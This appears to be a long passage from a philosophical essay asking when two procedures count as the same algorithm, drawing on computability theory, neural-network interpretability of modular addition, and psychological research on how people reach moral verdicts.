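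Yiannis Moschovakis, another logician, thinks it is a mistake to start from machines or their programs. Moschovakis (2000), in *What Is an Algorithm?*, asks which machine mergesort is supposed to be. Some machines sort the first half of the list before the second, some do the reverse, and others sort both at once. All of them carry out mergesort, and none has a better claim than the rest to be mergesort. The algorithm seems to lie in an equation that they all satisfy:

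sort(u) = merge(sort(first half of u), sort(second half of u)),

where u is a list with more than one item. (A list with one item or none is already sorted.) A similar equation defines "merge", which repeatedly compares the first items of two sorted lists and takes the smaller. From these equations alone, one can prove that mergesort never needs more than n log₂ n comparisons to sort n items, or 24 comparisons for eight items. The proof never mentions which half comes first.

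Moschovakis identifies an algorithm with a system of equations and a rule for reading the output from their solution. He calls this object a recursor. Two recursors are the same algorithm if we can pair their equations so that each equation depends on the others in its system in the same way as its partner does. Listing or solving the equations in a different order doesn't change the algorithm.

This definition has a surprising advantage. No general method can tell whether two programs compute the same function, as Rice's theorem shows. But Moschovakis (2021), in *Elementary recursive algorithms*, proves that there is a method for telling whether two programs express the same algorithm in his sense, provided that both use the same finite stock of basic operations on an infinite collection of objects. It works like this:

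1. Wherever a program applies one operation to the result of another, give the inner result a name and an equation of its own. Continue until no operation contains another.
2. The simplified program that results is always the same, apart from the names and order of its equations.
3. Simplify both programs and check that they have equally many equations.
4. Try every way of pairing the equations, and check whether the paired ones always agree. There are finitely many pairings, and because the equations are now so simple, a finite list of facts about the basic operations is enough to check them.

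So the stricter standard is easier to test, but its strictness has a drawback. If one program works out a quantity twice because it needs it in two places, and another works it out once and uses it twice, this definition counts them as different algorithms. Moschovakis accepts that result, but he admits that his relation is very fine and that the theory also needs coarser ones. Whether two programs carry out the same algorithm also depends on which operations count as basic, since a program can't divide in one step unless division is among them. The 2021 theorem doesn't cover programs that interact with their surroundings, so it applies to a judge who delivers a verdict on a case but not to Eve and Finn, who respond to arguments.

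These definitions show that sameness of procedure can be made mathematically exact, and even tested for, once we decide which differences to ignore. This is compatible with the view of Blass and colleagues, who deny only that a precise relation can capture the ordinary notion of an algorithm.

### From sameness to distance

If the trouble comes from having to decide whether two programs are the same, we might instead ask how far apart they are. Doubrovinski (2026) defines such a distance in *A metric on programs computing the same function*. It uses transformations, such as renaming variables, that must preserve the function computed by every program, not just by the two we want to compare.

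Each transformation s has a complexity K(s), which is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes it. To get from program i to program j, we apply a chain of transformations s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. The difficulty of the chain is the complexity of its hardest step, and the distance is the difficulty of the easiest chain:

d(i, j) = the minimum, over all chains from i to j, of the largest K(sₘ) in the chain.

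The allowed transformations don't include a switch that turns a comment into the working program and the working program into a comment. If they did, we could always turn program i into program j by copying j into i as a comment, one character at a time, and then flipping the switch. Every step would be very simple. The switch is excluded because it is safe only for programs whose two halves compute the same function, and there is no general way to check that they do. A transformation that flips the switch only where it is safe has to contain information about which programs are equivalent, and this makes it complex.

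Doubrovinski proves that every computable function has programs that are as far apart as you like. If no two programs for some function were further apart than a certain number C, we could list all the programs for that function by starting from one and applying the finitely many transformations of complexity C or less in every possible order. But a strengthened form of Rice's theorem implies that no mechanical procedure can produce that list.

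There is also no general way to calculate the distance. Doubrovinski proves that no method can estimate the distance between programs for a function with infinitely many inputs, even with an oracle, a device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. This rules out even very rough estimates, such as one that is always right to within a factor of a million. Calculating the distance takes a more powerful oracle, one that determines whether programs that use the first oracle will ever stop.

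The distance also bears on the series of 63 programs, because it never adds up small steps. If program j lies between i and k, then

d(i, k) ≤ max(d(i, j), d(j, k)).

The ends of a chain are therefore no further apart than its longest step. This restores transitivity, so for any r, "within distance r of each other" sorts programs into separate groups. But it gives up the intuition that made the series puzzling, which is that the first and last programs are far apart. They now count as close because a simple transformation leads from each program to the next, even though one looks up six facts and the other needs nine quintillion rows.

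The distance measures how much one has to know to be sure that replacing one program with the other is safe, which seems to differ from what people usually mean by a difference of algorithm. Dot's table is easy to derive from Ada's two tests by working through the 50 cases, so Dot and Ada are close. Two programs are never much further apart than the sum of their complexities, so any two short programs are close, however differently they work. The distance also depends, up to a fixed amount, on the programming language, so the figure for a single pair of short programs means little. The theorem about unlimited distance doesn't help with the 50 cases either, because it applies there only because no general method can confirm that a program gives no answer on any other input. Doubrovinski points out that the construction collapses for proofs of a given theorem, where a mechanical search can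 list them all. It is not known whether this distance is the only natural one with the right properties.

Sohail and Ali's more practical approach is to run each program and record whether its outputs are right, how its memory use and running time grow with larger inputs, and which basic operations it uses. These measurements serve as coordinates, and programs for the same algorithm should lie closer together than programs for different ones. Sohail and Ali collected 350 Python programs for three tasks (sorting a list, searching a list and testing for prime numbers) and labelled each with the algorithm its programmer had intended. A standard clustering method grouped the sorting programs by their measurements and matched the labels 79.1% of the time.

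This result is useful for detecting copied code, but it is weaker evidence about what an algorithm is, because the researchers set the number of groups for the clustering method in advance and the labels came from human judgements of the kind that Blass and colleagues consider subjective. Still, the result shows that those judgements correspond fairly well to measurable differences between programs, at least for textbook examples such as sorting.

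### One program, many algorithms

All the definitions so far treat sameness or closeness as mutual. In *Mathematical Informatics*, Seiller (2026) argues that the basic relation between programs and algorithms runs in one direction. Any program that carries out Euclid's algorithm by subtraction also carries out the division version, because repeated subtraction is one way to find a remainder. The reverse is false, since a program might find the remainder by long division. The subtraction version is therefore a more specific form of the division version, neither the same algorithm nor an entirely separate one.

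Seiller defines an algorithm as a diagram of points joined by arrows, where each arrow is labelled with an operation. A program implements the algorithm if we can build the program by replacing each arrow with a smaller program that performs its operation. Replacing an arrow with another algorithm produces a more specific algorithm. One program can therefore implement many algorithms at different levels of detail, so instead of asking whether two programs carry out the same algorithm, we can ask which algorithms they both carry out.

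Two programs that compute the same function always share at least one diagram, which has a single arrow labelled with the function itself. Seiller requires an algorithm to be a succinct description that helps people understand a program, which helps explain why such a diagram is useless. Most long programs have no succinct description, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long programs. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 binary digits but fewer than 2¹¹ strings of ten digits or less, so hardly any of the long strings can have a short one of its own. This argument assumes a fixed procedure that turns each description into just one program. Without that assumption, the one-arrow diagram would count as a short description of every program that computes its function.

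Seiller suggests that this matters for artificial neural networks, whose behaviour depends on large tables of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Listing all the numbers describes the network completely but doesn't explain it. Researchers have, however, found what look like algorithms in a few small networks, though they disagree about how many there are.

The best-known case is addition on a clock face, where 8 + 7 = 3 because the numbers start again after 12. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on this kind of addition and examined how they did it. The networks placed the numbers around a circle, but they didn't all use the circle in the same way. Some added the angles of the two numbers, as if turning the hand of a clock, and Zhong and colleagues named this method the Clock. It requires the network to multiply, because the cosine of a sum of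 angles is

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

Other networks used a method called the Pizza, which takes the point halfway between the two numbers on a clock face. The point halfway between 1 and 3 lies towards 2. The point halfway between 6 and 10 lies towards 8, on the same line through the centre. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and in general the line through the centre identifies the sum. Unlike the Clock, this method fails on a single circle when the two numbers are opposite each other. For example, 5 and 11 also add up to 4, but the point halfway between them is the centre, which doesn't indicate a line. These networks compensate by arranging the numbers around several circles in different orders.

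McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the two methods are the same algorithm. On their account, each circle only narrows down the answer, and the network combines several circles until a single number stands out. They compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you identify a number from 0 to 14 if you know its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. They think earlier researchers mistook differences between individual neurons for differences between algorithms.

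The two groups need not contradict each other. If Seiller is right that one program implements many algorithms, the networks can share an abstract algorithm while carrying out different versions of it, as programs can with Euclid's algorithm. The shared description better explains why separate networks arrive at similar solutions. But predicting which sums will give a network trouble requires knowing whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza, because only the Pizza has difficulty with numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

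### Do Ada and Ben share an algorithm?

Ada counts first, while Ben first checks whether the harm is a means, and each stops as soon as an act fails a test. Whether they are behaviourally equivalent depends on how their judgements are described. If each judgement is a single step, Ada, Ben and even Dot are equivalent, because all three go from the same case to the same verdict. But no two of them are equivalent if the description includes a record of the tests each judge has carried out.

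By Moschovakis's method, Ada and Ben follow different algorithms. In its simplest form, Ada's procedure has the main equation "if P, then Q, otherwise R", where P is the result of counting, Q is a further choice that depends on whether the harm is a means, and R is "forbid". Ben's main equation has the same form, but there P is the result of checking for means, Q is "forbid", and R is the further choice. The two systems of equations don't match under any pairing.

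This result reverses if both judges always carry out both tests, score each pass as 1 and each failure as 0, and permit the act if the product of the scores is 1. Multiplication gives the same product in either order, so the equations now match and there is only one algorithm. Yanofsky's rule about unrelated processes also gives one algorithm. The order of the tests therefore separates Ada from Ben only because each of them stops after a failure.

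We can also look for a more abstract algorithm that Ada and Ben share, as Seiller recommends. A diagram with one arrow, labelled "passes both tests", fits them both. But it also fits Dot, because her table gives the right result for that arrow, which is all the definition requires. A diagram with a separate arrow for each test excludes Dot, but the arrows have to come in some order, so it also excludes either Ada or Ben. In ordinary language, we can easily say "apply these two tests in either order, and stop if the act fails one". This describes Ada and Ben but not Dot, and it is probably what most people would mean by saying that Ada and Ben judge in the same way.

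Whether that counts as one algorithm or two depends on why we are asking, as it did with Euclid. The order of the tests is a detail to someone who wants to teach this morality to a child, but it matters to someone who has to rely on these two people when they are tired, because it can then decide the verdict. The purpose matters much less for Dot. She never applies either test, so any description that mentions the tests will separate her from the other two.

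## Do people who reach the same verdict get there in the same way?

Ada, Ben and Dot are easy to compare because we know their procedures in full, but nobody knows Bob's or Sally's in that detail. If both forbid an act, they can tell us their reasons, but people are often wrong about what led them to a verdict. Cognitive scientists have therefore looked for ways to infer a procedure indirectly. They began with vision, memory and language, and psychologists have since applied some of the same methods to moral judgement.

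### Levels of description

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr separated three questions about any system that processes information: what it computes and why, what representations and steps it uses, and what physical parts carry out the steps. His example was a cash register. It adds prices because addition suits shopping; for instance, the total doesn't depend on the order in which goods are rung up. One register may add in decimal and another in binary, which requires different steps, and either method can run on gears or transistors.

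Marr called the first level "computational", although it covers only the function and its purpose. The steps belong to his second level, the algorithmic one. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, point out that this naming causes confusion in debates about consciousness, because the claim that consciousness depends on computation might be about which functions a system computes or about how it computes them. Their example is Alan Turing's 1936 proof that his machines compute the same functions as Alonzo Church's lambda calculus, a system for writing functions. The proof shows how to translate each method into the other, but the methods are still different.

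In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), Zenon Pylyshyn used weak and strong equivalence as standards for judging models of the mind. Weak equivalence concerns only Marr's first level. Strong equivalence also requires the same algorithm and the same functional architecture, his term for the basic operations a system performs without intermediate steps.

Ada and Ben are weakly equivalent, but they are not strongly equivalent if the order of their tests counts as part of the algorithm. Even two people who both count first, as Ada does, could fail Pylyshyn's standard if one sees at a glance that five is more than three and the other has to count up from three to five.

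### What response times can reveal

Steps take time, so response times can help distinguish procedures that always give the same answer. Ada needs her second test only in the 20 cases where an act saves more people than it harms, so she carries out 70 tests over the 50 cases, or 1.4 per case. Ben needs his second test in the 25 cases where the harm is a side effect, so he carries out 75 tests, or 1.5 per case.

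| Kind of case | Number of cases | Ada's tests | Ben's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| More saved than harmed, side effect | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| More saved than harmed, means | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| No more saved than harmed, side effect | 15 | 1 | 2 |
| No more saved than harmed, means | 15 | 1 | 1 |

Average times are a poor guide because they are close together, and Ada would be slower overall if counting took more than 1.2 times as long as checking for means. The pattern across cases is more reliable because it holds however long each test takes. When the harm is a means, the numbers of people saved and harmed affect Ada's time but not Ben's. When an act saves no more people than it harms, Ben takes longer if the harm is a side effect than if it is a means, but Ada doesn't. Dot should take the same time on every case if she can go straight to the right row of her table.

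An imitator could defeat this method. Dot's table could have an extra column listing how long Ada took to answer each case, and Dot could wait that long before answering. She would then match Ada's verdicts and timing without applying either test.

Pylyshyn raised a more realistic difficulty in a dispute about mental images. Stephen Kosslyn had found that people who memorise a map and then scan it in their imagination take longer to move between points that are further apart. He inferred that mental images have something like a spatial layout. Pylyshyn replied that people know how long it takes to scan a real map and may reproduce that delay. When he asked people to imagine a light going off in one place and coming on in another, distance no longer affected how long they took. He concluded that timing reveals the basic operations only if people's beliefs and goals can't change it. They probably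 can in moral judgement, since someone who thinks a question of life and death deserves long thought may pause before giving a verdict that came to mind at once.

In moral psychology, timing is best known as a way to test Joshua Greene's dual-process theory. According to Greene, people tend to reach utilitarian verdicts by slow, deliberate reasoning and to forbid sacrifices because of a fast emotional reaction. If so, a deadline or a distracting task should make utilitarian verdicts rarer. *Resource-rational moral judgment*, by Wu, Ren and colleagues, cites several studies that found this effect, one that found none and one that found the opposite. Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because people can also be slow when two considerations are almost evenly balanced.

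### A standard between verdicts and algorithms

Pylyshyn's standard may be too strict for comparing very different kinds of mind. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, propose a weaker one. They rename Pylyshyn's standard "hard equivalence" and use "strong equivalence" for a match on seven features of how a person or machine works on a problem:

- making attempts and revising them;
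- returning to the problem on later occasions;
- tolerating uncertainty;
- responding to the material, as a painter responds to the canvas;
- deciding which problems are worth solving;
- answering to other people;
- being changed by the work.

Richardson and colleagues' main example of a system that fails this standard is Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues trained further on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts what people will do in new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. But it often still fits people's choices when researchers remove the instructions or make them misleading, which suggests that it doesn't use the instructions' meaning. Richardson and colleagues conclude that it is at most weakly equivalent to a person. They also cite a study by Rmus and colleagues, who gave thirty tasks to people and AI agents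 and could tell the two groups apart by how they worked, even on tasks where both performed equally well.

The seven features suit problems that take days or years. They might capture the difference between Sally, who keeps returning to the question of abortion and tests her view on her friends, and someone who decided once and never thought about it again. They are less useful for quick verdicts. Ada, Ben and Dot never revise an attempt or reconsider the question, so all three lack the same features and the proposal treats them as alike. It fails to distinguish Dot from the other two, although that is the easiest distinction to draw among the four judges.

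### Moral grammar

Linguists have argued for decades about whether speakers who accept the same sentences share a procedure. In *Knowledge of Language* (1986), Noam Chomsky proposed that linguistics should study I-language, where the "I" stands for internal, individual and intensional. An I-language is a state of one person's mind, not a collection of sentences that a community uses. Because it is intensional in the computer scientist's sense, two speakers who produce and accept exactly the same sentences by different procedures have different I-languages.

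Grammars can differ even when they allow the same strings of words. "Old men and women" can mean old men and old women, or old men and women of any age, depending on which words we group together. Two grammars could both allow the phrase but each permit a different one of these groupings. Chomsky also distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, which includes slips of the tongue and failures to follow very long sentences. The idea of a performance error in moral judgement relies on a similar distinction.

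John Rawls suggested in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that moral philosophers might learn from this approach, and the legal scholar John Mikhail developed the suggestion in *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011). Mikhail argues that people share an unconscious moral grammar. Most people permit a bystander to divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, but forbid pushing the stranger off the footbridge. Few can give a principle that explains both verdicts. The stories do not label the death as a means or a side effect, so listeners have to work this out. Mikhail proposes that they do it roughly as follows:

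1. Put the events in order of time.
2. Work out what causes what.
3. Identify the good and bad effects.
4. Infer which effects the person intends, as an end or as a means, and which are side effects.
5. Check whether the act includes something prohibited, such as using force on a person without consent.

Under the principle of double effect, an otherwise prohibited act may be permissible if its good effects outweigh the bad ones, the bad effects are not a means to the good ones, and no better option is available. Ada and Ben apply a simple version of this principle.

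Two further trolley cases test the role of means more carefully. In both, a bystander can divert the trolley onto a loop that leads back to the five people. In the first, a heavy man on the loop would stop the trolley, so his death is the means of saving them. In the second, a heavy object would stop it, and a man happens to be standing in front of the object. Nobody touches the victim in either case, but more people permit diverting the trolley in the second. This difference is much smaller than the one between the original bystander and footbridge cases, so physical contact or something else about the footbridge case must account for part of the larger difference.

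A shared moral grammar would support Yudkowsky's reliance on the psychological unity of humankind. But sensitivity to means and side effects does not show that people have a rule about them. *Resource-rational contractualism*, by Levine, Chater and colleagues, lists several theories that explain this sensitivity, and only some of them involve rules. On one view, people represent categories such as harm and intention, perhaps unconsciously, and apply principles to them. On another, certain kinds of action trigger an emotion, or people have learned to attach a negative value to them. These theories may predict the same verdicts.

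### Which grammar is in the head?

The philosopher W. V. Quine had already raised this problem for language in a 1970 paper, where he distinguished behaviour that fits a rule from behaviour guided by one. A falling stone's motion fits the law of gravity, while a person who learns a rule from a textbook and applies it is guided by it. Chomsky seemed to need something between the two, because native speakers follow rules they can't state. If two grammars allow exactly the same sentences, everything a speaker says fits both. Quine asked what evidence could then show which one was in the speaker's head.

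Ada's verdicts fit Ben's and Dot's procedures as well as her own. If she couldn't describe her tests, what would make it true that she was using them? The same question arises for Mikhail's theory, since most people can't state the principle of double effect.

Gareth Evans gave an answer in 1981, using a language with ten names, ten predicates and a hundred sentences, each made of one name and one predicate. We can describe what a speaker knows by listing the meanings of all hundred sentences, or by giving a meaning for each name and predicate and a rule for combining them. Both descriptions assign the same meaning to every sentence. Evans held that the second is true of a speaker if a single state of that speaker explains how they understand all ten sentences containing a given name. How people learn and forget could provide evidence of such a state. Someone who learned a new name would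 understand ten new sentences at once, and someone who lost a name through a brain injury would stop understanding all ten sentences containing it. Martin Davies developed this into a general requirement that the pattern of causes inside the speaker match the pattern of derivations in the theory.

Evans's idea separates Ada from Dot without relying on anything they say about themselves. Suppose an injury removes Ada's test for means, so that she treats every act as passing it. Ten of her verdicts change at once, because they all depended on that test, and she now judges exactly as Cal does. An injury to one row of Dot's table changes only one verdict, because each of her verdicts has its own row.

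The same injury would turn Ben into Cal too. If Ada and Ben lost the counting test instead, both would permit all 25 acts in which the harm is a side effect. So we can't tell them apart by removing a test, but we can by measuring their response times or by testing them when they are too tired to go beyond their first test, because they then disagree on 25 cases. Evans and Davies have a good answer to Quine when one theory has a single cause where the other has many. Their answer helps less when two theories contain the same parts and differ only in the order in which they use them.

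### Consequences, norms and doing nothing

Evidence of this kind is harder to collect from people, partly because ordinary trolley cases combine several influences. Someone who refuses to push the stranger may be obeying a norm against killing, or may prefer not to intervene. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a reversed version that separates these motives. A man is about to fall in front of the trolley, and you can grab his arm to stop him. The fall would kill him but save the five. Someone who obeys norms about killing and rescue will refuse to push the stranger but will grab the man's arm, while someone who prefers not to intervene will do neither.

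*Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) turns this idea into a general method. Each dilemma has four versions. Acting does more good than harm in two versions and more harm than good in the other two, and within each pair a norm forbids acting in one version and requires it in the other. For example, in two versions of one dilemma, the director of a hospital could give an infected student a drug that will stop a virus from spreading but will kill her. The virus is deadly to children and old people in one of these versions and causes only stomach cramps in the other. In the remaining two versions, the director could save the student by sending her home, at the risk of spreading the virus.

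The CNI model summarises the answers with three numbers between 0 and 1. C measures sensitivity to consequences, N measures sensitivity to norms, and I measures a preference for inaction. The model treats each answer as if consequences decided it with probability C. If they don't, norms decide it with probability N. If norms don't either, the person chooses inaction with probability I. We can write r for the probability that neither consequences nor norms decide and the person acts anyway, so that r = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I). The probability of choosing to act is then:

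| | Benefits greater than costs | Benefits smaller than costs |
|---|---|---|
| A norm forbids acting | C + r | r |
| A norm requires acting | C + (1 − C)N + r | (1 − C)N + r |

If C is 0.2 and N and I are both 0.5, for example, r is 0.2. The person then chooses to act 40% and 20% of the time when a norm forbids it, and 80% and 60% of the time when a norm requires it.

These formulas put consequences first only by convention. A second model that puts norms first predicts the same four percentages when N is 0.4, C is one third and I is still 0.5. The same adjustment works for any starting values, so people's answers can never show which comes first. We can use the model to find out that a person responds to both consequences and norms, but not to tell an Ada from a Ben. *Beyond Trolleyology* also says that the three numbers describe patterns in people's answers, not the mental processes behind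 them.

Researchers have nevertheless used the model to correct some hasty inferences about process. In two of the original studies, with 194 people each, a distracting mental task increased the preference for inaction but had no effect on sensitivity to consequences or norms. In an ordinary trolley case, more inaction would have appeared as fewer utilitarian verdicts, and a researcher might have concluded that the distraction had interfered with weighing harms and benefits. *Beyond Trolleyology* combined the studies of reflection and found that more reflection was associated with slightly greater sensitivity to both consequences (a correlation of 0.08) and norms (0.12). This is hard to reconcile with the simple view that deliberation favours consequences and intuition favours rules.

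Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, criticised the model partly because participants may disagree with the researchers about whether an act's benefits outweigh its costs, or about which norm applies. *Perceived Stress and Society-Wide Moral Judgment* reports that Gawronski and colleagues checked this against the data from their eight original studies. Five of the six scenarios generally worked as intended, but in the sixth, about an abduction, changing the norm had no significant effect. These results support the scenarios on average, but a particular person may still read one differently, and then C and N partly measure that person's view of the facts.

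### Accidents and intentions

Injuries and differences in development offer the kind of evidence Evans had in mind. Suppose Grace puts white powder in a friend's coffee, believing it is either sugar or poison. If her belief is correct, a judge who looks only at her intention will agree with one who looks only at what happens. The two judges will disagree if she poisons her friend by accident, or if she tries to and fails.

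In *Impaired theory of mind for moral judgment in high-functioning autism* (2011), Moran, Young and colleagues gave 13 autistic and 15 non-autistic adults 24 stories about harmless acts, intentional harms, failed attempts to harm and accidental harms. Participants rated each act from 1 (completely forbidden) to 7 (completely permissible). The groups did not differ reliably on the first three kinds of story, but the autistic group judged accidental harms less permissible (p < 0.009). The non-autistic group rated failed attempts clearly less permissible than accidental harms, while the autistic group did not reliably distinguish the two.

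The autistic participants had no general difficulty understanding false beliefs, since in a separate test they answered questions about characters' mistaken beliefs roughly as accurately as a comparison group. Moran and colleagues suggest that the autistic participants gave less weight to innocent intentions when these conflicted with a bad outcome. The researchers add that these stories have no correct answers, so a harsher verdict on an accident is not a mistake.

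The groups were small, so finding no difference on the other three kinds of story is weak evidence that the groups judge them alike. The result for accidents has more support. *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments* cites several studies in which autistic people judged accidental harm more harshly, and one with a contrary result.

The questions about false beliefs may be a better example of people reaching the same answer in different ways. *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal* suggests that autistic adults who pass these tests probably use verbal strategies to compensate for difficulties in understanding other minds. Moran and colleagues describe an eye-tracking experiment that supports this idea. Autistic adults correctly answered questions about what a person with a false belief would do, but unlike typically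 developing infants, they did not look in advance at the place where that person would act.

Split-brain patients have had epilepsy surgery that cut some or all of the fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. Brain-imaging studies had linked judgements about other people's beliefs to a region in the right half, while the left half normally controls speech. Miller, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues therefore expected patients with a complete cut to pay less attention to beliefs when giving spoken verdicts (*Abnormal moral reasoning in complete and partial callosotomy patients*, 2010). The researchers read 48 stories to six patients and 22 other people. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that followed what the person in the story believed.

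| Kind of story | Comparison group | Split-brain patients |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful belief, harmful outcome | 98% | 92% |
| Harmless belief, harmless outcome | 90% | 74% |
| Failed attempt to harm | 83% | 51% |
| Accidental harm | 61% | 11% |

When belief and outcome conflicted, the patients followed the belief 31% of the time on average and the comparison group 72%. Both groups condemned nearly all intentional harms. The surgery had changed many verdicts together, as we would expect if they had a common cause. A table like Dot's could produce this pattern only if the surgery happened to damage all the relevant rows.

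The explanation based on the right half of the brain is less secure. Three patients had only a partial cut, which appeared to have spared the fibres from the region in question, yet their verdicts were similar to those of the other patients. Miller and colleagues suggest that the region may depend on areas further forward. The patients' low average IQ (87.6) might also explain their verdicts, although six members of the comparison group with similar education based their verdicts on beliefs far more often than the patients did.

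Moran and colleagues report that a third group, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that is important for emotion, judged failed attempts to harm permissible. They seemed to understand the harmful intention but not to react to it. The autistic adults differed from others on accidents but not on failed attempts. So ordinary verdicts about blame probably depend on at least two parts that can fail separately, one that takes account of what a person believed and another that responds emotionally to a bad intention. This is evidence against a single sense of right and wrong, though it doesn't show the order in which the parts operate.

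### Rules as shortcuts to an agreement

Healthy people may also use different methods. Levine and colleagues start from contractualism, the view that morality consists of what rational people would agree to. They illustrate the ideal with John Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Suppose two people must divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. If the first person gets x tokens, the product is x × 2(10 − x), which is greatest when x is 5, so they receive $5 and $10. A utilitarian who wanted the largest total would give all ten tokens to the second person, for $20, but the first person would have no reason to agree.

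Levine and colleagues argue that people use shortcuts because real negotiation takes time and effort. People can imagine how the bargaining would go or rely on past agreements. They can also avoid considering each case separately by following a general rule about actions or weighing everyone's welfare in a standard way. *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an employee who has to submit a report by five o'clock every Friday. On most Fridays, someone who only follows the rule and someone who imagines discussing it with the supervisor will agree about when the report is due. But if the employee spends all of one Friday helping the supervisor with an emergency, the rule-follower will say that the report is still due at five, while the person who imagines the discussion will probably conclude that it can be late.

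Levine and colleagues' theory fits Marr's levels only loosely, with the ideal agreement as the function and the shortcuts as algorithms for computing it. The shortcuts sometimes give different verdicts, whereas two sorting algorithms, such as mergesort and quicksort, always give the same sorted list. Strictly speaking, the rule-follower and the person who imagines a negotiation compute different functions, and at best they share a target that both sometimes miss. If we treat people's departures from the ideal as performance errors, two people could share a morality in the sense of aiming at the same ideal while failing even the test of extensional equivalence.

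It is also unclear whether people are aiming at an agreement. Lieder, Cheung and Maier point out in *What is Morality for* that other moral theories, such as some forms of consequentialism, can explain moral rules as shortcuts in the same way. If a rule is an easy-to-compute approximation to both the best agreement and the best outcome, following it doesn't show which of the two people are aiming at. Levine and colleagues themselves exclude some moral judgements from their theory, such as condemnation of acts that harm nobody.

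Wu and colleagues tested whether people turn to more demanding methods when more is at stake. They divided 200 people into four groups of 50. Two groups read about a doctor with ten patients waiting in line. In one version none of the patients was seriously ill, and in the other some were. The first patient in line never had the worst symptoms. When some patients were seriously ill, the average rating for treating the first patient first fell from 5.6 to 4.0 on a seven-point scale, and the rating for treating someone else first rose from 4.2 to 5.4. The other two groups read about Hank, whom a stranger offers money to paint ten neighbours' front doors blue without asking them. The average rating for accepting was 4.4 when the offer was $50,000 and 5.3 when it was $5 million.

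The results agree with the theory, but they could also occur without a change of method. A person who always weighs the value of queueing against the patients' needs would also be more willing to break the rule when the needs are greater. Each person read only one version, so nobody in the experiment switched methods between versions.

### Does one person use one procedure?

If people choose among several methods, Bob may not always use the same one, so asking whether he and Sally use the same method may be the wrong question.

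In *Moral judgement by the disconnected left and right cerebral hemispheres*, Steckler, Hamlin and colleagues (2017) tested J.W., one of the patients in Miller and colleagues' study. They showed him short plays without words in which one character tried to help a puppet and another tried to hinder it, or hindered it by accident, and then asked him to point to the nicer character. Each half of the brain controls the opposite hand. When the characters differed only in their intentions, J.W. chose the one with better intentions in 20 of 26 trials with his left hand, but in only 14 of 26 with his right, which is close to chance. Once, when asked for his reasons, he said that girls with blonde hair can't be trusted.

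The experiment tested one man after major surgery, and "nicer" need not mean morally better. Steckler and colleagues suggest that the left half of his brain may not have treated the question as a moral one. The experiment shows that two ways of judging can exist in one brain after the connection between its halves has been cut, but not that they operate separately in everyone else.

J.W. may also have had two ways of judging with the same half of his brain. Families of split-brain patients mostly report no change in their personality, which is surprising if the patients ignore other people's intentions. Miller and colleagues favour the explanation that the surgery disrupts a fast, automatic way of taking account of beliefs, and that patients can compensate by reasoning explicitly when they have more time. In one story, a waitress serves a customer sesame seeds that she wrongly believes will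 cause an allergic reaction. J.W. called this permissible, then added unprompted that sesame seeds are tiny and don't hurt anybody. Miller and colleagues think he sensed that his verdict was not quite right. If they are right about compensation, a patient could reach the same verdicts after surgery as before it, but by slower, explicit reasoning.

People without brain injuries show milder signs of variety. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, people asked what they would do are less sensitive to norms (a correlation of −0.15) and more inclined towards inaction (0.22) than people asked what is acceptable. Asking people to think of reasons for their choices increases their sensitivity to norms, however long they take. What determines which method people use is uncertain. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) argues that it can't be mental capacity alone,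 partly because people differ in which kinds of judgement they prefer.

But people's answers are fairly stable. When researchers gave 195 Americans the CNI dilemmas twice, a month apart, the correlation between the two occasions was 0.81 for sensitivity to consequences and 0.84 for sensitivity to norms, though only 0.41 for the preference for inaction. People who were more sensitive than others to consequences or norms the first time tended to be so again. They may have used the same procedure both times, or the same mixture of procedures.

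A defender of strong equivalence can count Bob's whole mixture of methods as one procedure, including whatever determines which method he uses on a given day. But Sally would then share his procedure only if she switched methods at the same levels of stakes, tiredness and time pressure, and two people who agreed on every principle might easily differ in that. It seems more useful to ask which methods each of them can use. If Sally usually follows a rule and Bob usually imagines what everyone would agree to, but each can do both, Bob can still follow Sally's reasoning and point out where it goes wrong.

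## What decides which computation a brain is carrying out?

When Bob points out where Sally's reasoning went wrong, he assumes that she was trying to compute one thing and got a different result. All the standards of sameness so far rest on a similar assumption. We know Ada's rule because we chose it, but somebody has to work out what Sally's brain is computing.

In the 2008 discussion of Yudkowsky's essays, Richard Chappell asked which facts about Bob and Sally would make it true that one of them is miscalculating, rather than that they are calculating different things.

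Another reader answered that a person's morality is whatever computation their brain performs when they wonder what to do. Chappell replied that this doesn't settle which computation that is, because the answer depends on how we "abstract and idealize" the brain. Abstracting means leaving out detail, such as the exact timing of each nerve impulse, and idealising means treating some of what the brain does as a mistake. Chappell thought the physical facts leave the answer open unless there are basic facts about which idealisations are correct.

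A third reader agreed that the physical facts don't settle which computation Bob's brain is carrying out, but thought they leave everything else open too. The reader pointed out that bridges stand up even though no engineer has a perfect model of the universe. This would be a good reply if the only problem were that our models of Bob are imperfect. But one engineer's model can be better than another because whether the bridge holds doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Chappell doubted that anything similar makes one account of Bob's morality better than another.

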